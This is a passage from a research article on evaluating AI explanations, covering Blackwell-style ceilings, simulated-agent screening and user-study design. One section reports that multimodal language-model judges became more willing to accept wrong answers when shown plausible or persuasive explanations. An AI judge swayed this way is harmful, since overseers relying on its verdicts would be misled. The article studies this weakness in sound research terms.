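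The result holds because the method allows only one explanation, $z=\mathcal E(x,\hat y)$, once $x$ and $\hat y$ are known. Seeing $z$ therefore cannot change the reasoner's beliefs, so $p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(s\mid x,\hat y)$. With the same beliefs, they choose the same action and get the same score. The general principle is Blackwell's theorem from the 1950s, which implies that processing a signal without further access to the state cannot make it more valuable. The result also covers methods such as LIME that use random sampling, because random noise carries no information about the patient. The prediction is also redundant given the input, because the model computes it from the input.

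The glioma network bases its grade on a hospital's tag in the scan, so a heatmap that highlights the tag would alert a surgeon to the problem. The heatmap makes no difference to the ideal reasoner, who can already see the tag and knows how often the network is wrong on scans that have it.

The result does not cover explanations that bring in new facts about the case. If a language model searches the web and quotes a document the user has not seen, the quotation is not a function of the user's question and the model's answer, so even an ideal reasoner could learn from it.

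How much an explanation could add also depends on what the person is uncertain about. A surgeon verifying a grade is uncertain about the patient, and the network stays fixed, whereas an auditor is uncertain about the network. Two networks could give the same scan the same grade, one because of the tumour and the other because of the tag. Their heatmaps would differ, so an ideal auditor could learn something from the heatmap. Hullman applies the ceiling to audits too, arguing that explanations are functions of the model. The ceiling holds if the auditor has the whole model and unlimited ability to analyse it, but the auditor in her example sees only inputs, outputs and explanations, so the explanations could add information.

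The ceiling is not much use for the goal of understanding, because an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each output goes with each input already knows what the network will do on every scan. A more useful starting point is someone who doesn't know the model and sees one prediction with its explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when the explanation narrows down what the model might do on other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

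The answer, proved for data in tables, depends on how simple the person already knows the model to be. One prediction and its gradient completely determine a linear model. But if the model might also have tiny wiggles, the gradient rules out nothing about its predictions on other cases, because a wiggle at that one point could produce any gradient without changing them. Similarly, SHAP scores are informative if the model is known to be a decision tree of limited depth, but not if the tree could have any depth. This standard is strict because it counts only behaviour that an explanation rules out entirely. Someone who thinks such wiggles are possible but unlikely could still reasonably learn from a gradient. Even so, the proofs show that people who generalise from one heatmap are assuming the model behaves in roughly the same way nearby.

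### How an explanation can still help people

People are not ideal reasoners, and working out what an input implies takes effort. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes a similar point about machine learning. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation cannot add information to data, but this assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A limited observer can learn something new from the result. For example, the prime factors of a large number follow from the number, but someone who cannot factor it would learn a lot from seeing them.

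So if an explanation computed from the input and prediction improves someone's decisions, they must not have been making full use of that input and prediction. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A *misinformed* person extracts only a blurred version of the information in the input. For example, a surgeon might overlook a faint region on a scan, and a heatmap could lead them to it. A *misoptimising* person has sound beliefs but chooses unreliably, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation that highlights features could help them judge whether to follow the prediction, because they could compare those features with the ones they would have used.

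In both cases the person needs some knowledge of the task. Someone who knows nothing about brain tumours cannot judge whether a highlighted region is a good reason for the grade. To help them, an explanation would have to include direct evidence about whether the grade is right, such as the probability that it is. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman calls it ironic that researchers often do not count uncertainty measures as part of explainable AI.

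Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They show that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, explanations can improve people's understanding of what the model will predict, but not of the right answer or of when the model is wrong. In their experiments, participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers kept them from using intuition, and when the explanation fitted their intuitions. As the researchers say, these experiments do not directly test the theorems. The experiments also measure agreement, which is good only when the AI is right.

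Researchers disagree about how much this leaves for explanations to do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without containing any direct information about the right answer. Both views fit the case of a heatmap that directs a surgeon to a region they can judge for themselves. The heatmap helps the surgeon verify the grade, though it would add nothing for an ideal reasoner. The remaining disagreement is about how often people have knowledge that an explanation could help them use, a question that theory cannot settle.

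If explanations work by getting people to use information they would otherwise miss, it makes sense to design them around that information. Guo, Wu and colleagues modified SHAP to show which features account for the value that a prediction adds to people's own judgements. In an experiment with crowd workers, ordinary SHAP scores reduced errors compared with people deciding alone, and the reduction was larger when this explanation was added.

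### A worked example

Suppose that an AI's answers are right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer pays 1, accepting a wrong one costs 3, and rejecting an answer pays 0. If a person rejects a share $w$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones, their average payoff is

$$0.8\,(1-r)-3\times 0.2\,(1-w).$$

An ideal reasoner who knows only the 80% figure should accept every answer, which scores $0.8-0.6=0.20$, because rejecting every answer would score 0. A reasoner who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would score 0.80.

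Now suppose the explanation is a warning that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones have the warning, so an answer with a warning has only a 40% chance of being right. Accepting an answer scores better than rejecting it on average only when that chance is above 75%, so the ideal reasoner rejects these answers. The reasoner accepts answers without a warning, which are right 90% of the time. The average score is $0.72-0.24=0.48$.

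Real people may use the warning less well. For example, they might reject 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones without it, and 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones with it.

| Who decides | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only the 80% figure | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| People without the warning | 30% | 10% | 0.30 |
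| People with the warning | 45% | 15% | 0.35 |
| Ideal reasoner with the warning alone | 60% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Ideal reasoner with perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

If the cases contain enough information to tell every right answer from every wrong one, the theoretic value is $0.80-0.20=0.60$. People score 0.30 by themselves, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them, so the human-complementary value is $0.80-0.30=0.50$. The explanation raised people's score from 0.30 to 0.35, so its behavioural value is 0.05 out of a possible 0.50.

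The table also splits the rest into two parts. People would have scored 0.48 by simply obeying the warning, so they lost 0.13 by using it badly. Training them or presenting the warning differently might recover some of that. Nobody could gain the remaining 0.32 by relying on this warning alone, because the warning misses 40% of wrong answers and appears on some right ones. If the cases don't contain enough information to identify every wrong answer, part of that 0.32 was never available.

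*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) divides the loss by cause, which helps explain why people use a signal badly. People may start from the wrong prior belief, fail to take in the signal, adjust their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose an action that does not fit their beliefs. The loss from a wrong prior can be large. Someone who thought the AI was right 95% of the time and updated perfectly on a warning would put the chance of a right answer at 76%. That is just above the 75% threshold, so this person would accept every answer and get no benefit from the warning.

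Calling this person's reasoning biased would be unfair if nobody had told them that the AI is right 80% of the time. Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in how people decided, only 10 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision. If participants don't know that accepting a wrong answer loses three times as much as accepting a right one gains, they could sensibly accept an answer they think is 60% likely to be right.

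### Limits

The result can depend heavily on the payoff. In the worked example, the warning leads people to reject 3 more wrong answers and 4 more right ones in every 100 cases. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong acceptance, this is an improvement. If the researcher had instead counted correct decisions, the warning would have looked slightly harmful, because accuracy fell from 78% to 77%. Given the same choices, the warning helps only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.33 times the reward for accepting a right one.

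People often disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and a doctor may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a younger patient than for an older one. When the payoff is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest result. For a choice between two actions, each payoff corresponds to a threshold for how sure a person must be before acting, so the researcher can calculate the value at each threshold. This is easy for an ideal reasoner, whose choices follow from the payoff, but harder for real participants, who might have chosen differently under another payoff. Asking participants for probabilities under a proper scoring rule helps, because the researcher can then calculate which actions those beliefs would justify under other payoffs.

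Images and long texts cause a different problem because no two are identical. An ideal reasoner fitted to past data could memorise the answer for each one and get a perfect but meaningless score. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar inputs and treat each group as a single signal. They look for the grouping with the highest score, provided that the score is nearly as good on held-out data.

Grouping the inputs makes the calculation possible, but the resulting ceiling applies only to someone who sees just the groups. A radiologist looking at the full X-ray might notice something that the grouping discarded and score above the ceiling. A low estimate could therefore mean that the task has little room for improvement or that the grouping was poor. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the grouped inputs in any later user study, so that the ceiling applies to them. That is reasonable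 for a table of house features, but a radiologist probably could not work from a composite of many patients' X-rays.

People may also know things that are not in the input. A surgeon who has examined the patient has information that the scan lacks, and could beat an ideal reasoner who has only the scan. The human-complementary value partly allows for this, because it includes the person's own judgement. It assumes that whatever people know eventually shows up in their judgements, but a yes-or-no answer can leave out much of what a person knows. A surgeon who rejects a grade because of a slight doubt gives the same answer as one who rejects it because of an obvious error.

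Finally, some decisions have no right answer that a researcher could check. Hullman, Guo and Ustun accept that past data may be a poor guide to choices such as which unusual start-up to invest in, and that other choices are too personal for a common payoff. A reader's comment on Hullman's blog post gives an example in which the payoff is incomplete. An AI counsellor correctly advises a student not to major in physics, because she is likely to regret it, and the explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students who saw this explanation would enrol out of indignation and do worse on a measure of regret, even though it told them something they cared about. Researchers could add such values to the payoff, but they would have to know about them before running the test.

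## Screening explanations before recruiting people

Only an experiment with people can measure how much an explanation helps them, but such experiments are expensive. Comparing the 16 heatmap methods from the glioma study with no heatmap, using 20 neurosurgeons for each condition, would require 340 neurosurgeons. The larger of the two glioma studies described earlier had 35. The ideal reasoner's ceiling is the same for every method, so it cannot narrow the choice. Researchers have therefore developed cheap computer tests that can rule out weak explanations before they recruit people.

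### Training an algorithm on what participants would see

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replace the participant with a machine learning model, which they call an agent. They build a dataset in which each example contains exactly what a participant would see on one question, together with the right answer. They then train the agent to predict the answer from that display, and take its accuracy on new examples as a measure of how much the display reveals about the answer. They repeat this for each explanation method and for a display with no explanation.

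If the payoff is accuracy, the agent's score estimates $R_V$, the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the display. The estimate tends to be too low because the agent learns from a limited number of examples and may miss a pattern. For the same reason, an explanation can help the agent even when it would not help an ideal reasoner.

The team tried this on three tasks and compared the agents with people:

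- **Forward simulation.** The participant predicts a model's output on a new input. The human results came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal.
- **Counterfactual reasoning.** The participant sees the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, and judges whether the model would predict a higher price if the item were longer.
- **Finding a data bug.** The participant judges whether a model that predicts income learned from faulty data, in which the average age, 38, had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

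For each of the last two tasks, the team recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 per display. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The explanation methods included Anchors and generalised additive models (GAMs). Anchors gives a rule, such as a set of feature values that nearly always leads to the same prediction. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can see each feature's contribution directly.

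| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding a data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
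| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents in the first two tasks had 1,000 training examples. In the third, each question showed 1,000 cases at once.

No method is best for every task. LIME was the only useful explanation for counterfactual reasoning but was nearly useless for finding the bug. Its usefulness for counterfactual reasoning makes sense because LIME fits a simple model around the input, and that model's weight for length shows whether the price rises with length near that input. A SHAP score shows how much the item's current length added to its price, so a long table could have a positive score even if making it longer would lower the price.

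Large differences between agents also appeared between people, but small ones did not. In the counterfactual task, agents did slightly better with SHAP or a GAM than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the differences between people were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to act only on significant differences between agents. They also warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's accuracy. With LIME in the counterfactual task, people were right 69% of the time, against nearly 100% for the agent. Their accuracy varied a lot, probably because only some of them worked out how to use the scores.

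Simulation can also improve the design of a study. An agent that saw one case and its SHAP scores found the data bug 63% of the time, while one that saw 100 cases found it 99.8% of the time. A study that showed people one case at a time would have made SHAP look useless for this task, so the team showed people scatter plots of 1,000 cases.

This is good evidence that the method can pick out explanations that nearly reveal the answer, but three tasks are too few to show that it works for subtler ones. The forward simulation result is also weaker than it looks, because the LIME display included the output of LIME's own simple model for the case, and the agent could get most answers right by copying it. When the agent saw only the feature weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%.

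### Removing the explanation before the test

An explanation that leaks the answer can score perfectly without teaching anyone how the model works. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this by showing explanations only during training. They train a student model to imitate the outputs of the model under study, the teacher. One copy of the student learns from inputs and outputs, and another also gets explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The value of the explanations is $A_E-A_0$, where $A_E$ is the share of outputs that the student trained with explanations predicts correctly and $A_0$ is the share for the other student.

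The main teacher model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review. In one version of the training, a penalty pushed the student to give more weight to the highlighted words. In another, the student had to predict both the teacher's output and the highlighted words.

With 1,000 training reviews, a student without explanations matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Highlights based on attention, the weights the teacher's network gives to words when combining them, raised this to 93.9%. With LIME's highlights, the match was 91.3%. The researchers also tried highlights that simply encoded the teacher's output, marking the first tenth of the words if it was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. These would have earned a perfect score in a test that showed explanations alongside the final questions, but here they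 reduced the match to 82.8%.

Comparing an explanation method with no explanation can overstate its benefit, so a fairer baseline is a fake explanation in the same format. For one weaker student model trained on 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%, but highlighting random words raised it to 75.8%. Most of that student's gain seems to have come from having highlights to predict, regardless of which words were highlighted.

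The rankings of methods agreed moderately well across different student models, but Pruthi and colleagues could not confirm them with people. They split 30 crowd workers into three groups and showed them 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and highlights, then asked them to predict the teacher's outputs on 20 more. Accuracy was 69% for workers shown attention highlights, 68% for those shown LIME highlights and 75% for those shown randomly highlighted words. None of the differences was significant, and with so few people the study could have missed a real one. But the results gave no sign that the best method for student models was also the best for people.

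The gap could be general. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants alter inputs and watch how a text classifier's predictions and explanations changed. Participants predicted its output on new inputs only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations did not help. This held even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and so is completely described by a list of those weights.

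Such results are a reason to be cautious about tuning explanations to suit a machine student, as *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) does. Pruthi and colleagues note that a student could imitate the teacher perfectly if the explanation were all of the teacher's weights, but no person could use that explanation. They restrict explanations to formats that people can read, but an explanation in a readable format can still contain a useful pattern that only a machine can detect.

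### Correlating plausibility with the right answer

Agents and students can exploit any pattern in an explanation. A surgeon who looks at a heatmap mostly asks whether it seems reasonable. The measure that Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* assumes that people use explanations in this way. For an explanation goal $g$, it is

$$U_g=\rho(p,\,s_g),$$

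where $p$ is the plausibility of each explanation, $s_g$ is the fact that the user wants to detect, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them over many cases. For verifying decisions, $s_g$ is whether the model's output is wrong. For discovering bias, it is whether the model used a biased feature, and other measures check directly whether a heatmap highlights a known spurious signal.

A simple model of teamwork shows why the correlation matters. Suppose a person either accepts the AI's answer or falls back on their own independent judgement. Let the AI be right with probability $A$ and the person with probability $H$, and let the person accept right answers with probability $a_1$ and wrong ones with probability $a_0$. Together they are right with probability

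$$A\,a_1+H\,\bigl[A(1-a_1)+(1-A)(1-a_0)\bigr].$$

If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a person who relies on it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. With $a_1=a_0=a$, the formula reduces to $aA+(1-a)H$, which is never higher than the better of $A$ and $H$, so complementary performance is impossible however convincing the explanations are.

In *Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2022) computed the correlation between plausibility and decision quality for the 16 heatmap methods on glioma grading. They measured plausibility as the share of the heatmap inside the tumour's outline, and decision quality as the probability that the network gave to the true grade. Most correlations were low to moderate, typically around 0.3 to 0.4. Feature ablation and occlusion, which blank out parts of the scan and record how the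 output changes, had the highest correlation at 0.52, and GradCAM had the lowest at 0.13. SmoothGrad, the method that surgeons rated highest on average in the earlier study, ranked twelfth at 0.32.

Whether a correlation is high enough for verification depends on the costs of the errors and on how well people already do. The warning in the previous section's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 with wrong answers, and it raised the ideal reasoner's payoff from 0.20 to 0.48. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore not enough to establish Jin and colleagues' conclusion that even the best methods are inadequate for verification.

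There are better reasons to doubt the heatmaps. The network's probability for the true grade also varies among correctly graded scans, so a method could achieve its correlation by separating easy scans from slightly harder ones, without revealing which grades are wrong. The computed score also uses the tumour's outline in place of a surgeon's judgement, but surgeons barely agreed on which heatmaps were plausible. Finally, the network's confidence might indicate errors as well as any heatmap does, which would make it the natural baseline.

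The measure is unsuitable for goals that don't require the user to judge plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh name three: making a model understandable, making its workings transparent, and making the whole system trustworthy. A caption can make an implausible explanation easy to understand, transparency depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and trust in a system depends on its record over many decisions. A simulated agent or a student is a better screen for understanding a model, because both test whether the explanation helps predict the model's output.

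### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can read a written explanation and answer a study's questions without training for the task, so it is tempting to use one in place of a participant. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a passage, one question with the smaller model's answer, and a second question about the same passage. It predicted the smaller model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

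Reasoning traces helped most, raising the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Showing the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the first answer added 10 to 17 points, and a justification written after the answer added 3 to 4. Showing only the most influential word made almost no difference. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points, so good writing alone does not explain the improvements seen with this stand-in.

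Much of the gain from reasoning traces had little to do with the particular model that wrote them. Traces from Llama-3, one of the three models, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it was predicting Llama-3 and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the others. So about three quarters of the gain probably came from help with the passage, which any competent reader could use to predict any competent model's answers. The remaining 6 points are a better estimate of what the traces revealed about Llama-3.

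Hong and Roth also ran a teacher-student test. Its results tended to agree with GPT-5-mini's for reasoning traces but not for highlighted text, though each comparison used only three models and two scoring methods. These comparisons don't show how closely a language model's gains from explanations match a person's. The same explanations may not help both, even though models often agree with people when rating answers.

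When verifying answers, a model standing in for a person may also accept one simply because its explanation sounds good. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations.

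| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept everything. Cai and colleagues separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using signal detection theory. If $w$ and $r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

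$$d'=z(w)-z(r),\qquad c=\tfrac12\,[z(w)+z(r)].$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures how reluctant the judge is to accept an answer. On average, explanations reduced $c$ by about 0.4 and did not clearly change $d'$. The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points and the shift was hard to see from accuracy alone. Empty text in the form of an explanation did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to the content.

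Explanations changed the open-source models' responses most. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected *more* wrong answers when given explanations, though on a second set of images explanations made Luna more accepting.

These models were judging answers, not imitating people, but the result still matters for simulated studies of verification. People can also accept convincing explanations too readily, so a persuadable model might be a realistic participant, but Cai and colleagues did not compare models with people. A persuadable model is a poor screen for useful information unless the researcher reports results for right and wrong answers separately, because a rise in acceptance could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit.

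### When to go on to a user study

Screening can show that a display lacks the information needed for a task, but not that people will notice the information or use it well. Even a negative result is not conclusive, because an agent can fail when the information is there. In the data bug task, a differently built agent that saw SHAP scores for 100 cases was right only 58% of the time, and needed 4.5 times as much training data to reach 99.5%. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the agent a display known to contain the answer. If the agent fails on that display too, the problem is with the agent.

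The agent may also lack knowledge that participants have. Guo and colleagues point out that a weak signal can be more useful to people than it appears in isolation if it helps them use what they already know. For example, a note that an AI is generally unreliable doesn't identify which answers are wrong, but it could prompt a surgeon to rely more on their own examination of the patient.

A reasonable rule is to compare each explanation with a fake one in the same format, and to decide in advance the smallest gain that would justify a study:

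| Result of screening | Next step |
|---|---|
| The agent fails even when the display contains the answer | Fix the agent and repeat the test |
| The gain is clearly too small, and participants know nothing relevant that the agent lacks | Discard the explanation |
| The gain is small, but participants have relevant knowledge that the agent lacks | Run a small pilot with people |
| The gain is large enough, and separate figures for each kind of error show a real improvement | Run a user study |
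| The estimate is too uncertain to tell | Test the agent on more cases |

For glioma grading, GradCAM would be among the first methods to drop, since its correlation was 0.13 and varied by about that much between trained networks. Feature ablation and occlusion would be the best candidates for a study, provided they give information about errors that the network's confidence does not. Comparing both with a no-heatmap condition would take 60 neurosurgeons, at 20 per condition, instead of 340. That is still more than the earlier study recruited, so each surgeon might have to grade scans under more than one condition.

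## Designing the user study

A user study measures how well people do the task when given the explanations that passed screening. Seemingly minor design choices can change the result, and the most basic is which task participants do. Instead of having participants make a real decision, researchers have often used the shortcut of asking them to predict the AI's output or to say which explanation they trust or prefer. Predicting the output is the right task when the goal is to understand the model, but it is a shortcut when the goal is to verify a decision.

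*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with real decisions. Crowd workers saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

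In the first experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content with an explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. People who saw explanations got one kind of explanation for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

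| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | 40% with similar plates, 41% with lists | 63% with similar plates, 48% with lists |

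People were equally accurate with both explanations in the first experiment. The decision-makers preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision.

The two experiments also paid different amounts ($2 and $5), so the task may not be the only reason their rankings differ. The conflict between preference and performance is stronger evidence, because it appeared among the same 65 people.

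### Participants

Participants must have any specialised knowledge the task needs, so a study of glioma heatmaps needs neurosurgeons. Lay people are suitable for tasks that need only everyday knowledge and for piloting a study's instructions.

The reasons for using lay people as participants are mostly practical. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Chen and Talwalkar describe how hard it was to run a study with fraud analysts, who had to take time from their daily work. For a different application, matching papers to peer reviewers, an expert helped them design a simplified task that other people could do.

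A job title does not guarantee skill at the task in the study. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without AI, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the crowd workers 71%, after both had completed a short training module. When both groups had advice from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time, the crowd workers followed it more often, including when it was wrong. They still scored higher than the tutors across all conditions, 75% against 71%, because the advice was better than either group's own judgement. The tutors might have scored higher if accepting wrong advice had carried a heavy penalty. Researchers should therefore measure how well participants do unaided before treating them as experts.

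### Comparison groups

The choice of comparison group determines what a study can show about the explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than on their own. But nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone could account for the whole improvement.

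A full design has five groups:

| What participants see | What the group adds to the study |
|---|---|
| The case alone | How well people do unaided |
| The case and the AI's answer | The effect of advice |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | The effect of knowing how likely the answer is to be right |
| The same, with a meaningless explanation | The effect of having an explanation on the screen |
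| The same, with the real explanation instead | The effect of the explanation's content |

The group without AI also shows how hard the cases are, which helps keep ordinary errors from being mistaken for overreliance. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, crowd workers who saw the AI's answer were wrong on 76% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Workers without AI were wrong on 54% of the same kind of case, so the advice accounts for only 22 percentage points of the errors.

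Researchers should also report how accurate the AI is on its own, which they can measure without participants. Without this figure, readers can't tell whether a study achieved complementary performance. *AutoAnalysis*, an automated review of research on people working with AI, can compute the team's gain over the better of the person and the AI only for experiments that tested the AI alone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026).

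The AI's confidence score is the hardest of the simple baselines to beat. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing the AI's confidence. If an explanation helps people more than the AI's answer alone but no more than a confidence score, there is little reason to build it.

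The group with a meaningless explanation works like the placebo group in a drug trial. Just believing that an AI is helping can have an effect. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) describes experiments in which a sham AI improved people's experience of a task and changed their decisions. An explanation could similarly make people more confident, or prompt them to look at a case for longer, whatever it contains. A good placebo, such as a heatmap from a different scan, has the same format and size as the real explanation.

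*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless placebo explanations made it harder to judge how well the AI was performing. A real explanation might beat the placebo only because the placebo is distracting, so people who see the real explanation should also do better than people who see none.

### When people decide, and how often the AI is wrong

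Some researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, so that they can see which answers people change. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used this method with 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. The participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's answer, which was right 73% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong.

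Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may change how people respond to the AI. The longer participants spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. If surgeons will see the AI's grade as soon as they open a scan, a study in which they grade it first tests a different workflow. The safest choice is to copy the planned workflow and use a separate group to measure unaided performance.

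Researchers must also decide how many wrong outputs to show. At the glioma model's real error rate of 12%, a surgeon would have to grade about 33 scans to see four wrong grades. Including extra errors is much quicker. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for instance, each participant saw eight science and mathematics problems, and the AI was wrong on four.

But extra errors can change the best decision. Under the payoffs in the earlier worked example, someone with no other information should accept every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time, but reject every answer from one that is right half the time. Participants who don't know the error rate will probably guess it from experience, so Hullman and colleagues recommend telling them the rate before they start.

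After the study, the researcher can calculate the average payoff at the real error rate from how often people rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones. This assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer. The researcher can test that assumption with a small extra group that sees errors at the real rate.

The choice of errors to show people also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites experiments in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. Drawing errors at random from the AI's real mistakes is safer than choosing the most obvious ones.

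### Payment and time

Most participants in these studies are crowd workers, who lose nothing in real life if they accept a wrong answer. A bonus can give them something at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found that 52 mentioned a bonus. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and they most often based performance bonuses on accuracy.

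Hullman and colleagues advise paying participants by the same rule used to score the results. In the worked example, participants could gain 5 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for rejecting an answer. They would then do best to accept an answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. A bonus for accuracy would lower that threshold to 50%, so participants who did what the bonus rewarded could look careless in the analysis.

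Participants also have to know the rule that sets their pay. Only 5 of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers told people about their pay. An easy fix is to include a question about the bonus in a comprehension test before the task, as one team did.

Evidence is mixed on whether bonuses change behaviour. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake did not change people's trust in a model. Even if the bonus has little effect on effort, participants who are told about it learn what counts as a good decision.

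Using explanations takes time, so researchers should record that time and decide in advance how much accuracy must improve to justify it. In the tutoring experiment, people took 6 to 7 seconds per case with the AI's answer alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

Decision times can also show whether people read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people tested this way missed it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer before deciding. Excluding everyone who was fast would be a mistake, because final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those taking more than 20 seconds. Many people seem to have glanced at the AI's answer, seen that it matched their own, and moved on.

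### Randomisation and analysis

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but exclusions can undo this. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment that excluded 209 of 551 people, about 143 of them from the group with no AI support. The people who remained in that group were probably more careful or more able than those in the other groups, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was. Researchers should report exclusions for each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

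When participants are scarce, each one can work under several conditions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but practice and tiredness can affect the result. Researchers usually vary the order of conditions between participants to counter this. Each case should also appear under different conditions for different people, so that the easy cases don't all fall under one condition.

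The analysis has to allow for repeated answers by the same person. Ten answers from one careful participant say less about people in general than one answer from each of ten participants. A standard way to handle this is a mixed-effects model. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ catches wrong answer $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if they saw an explanation. Then

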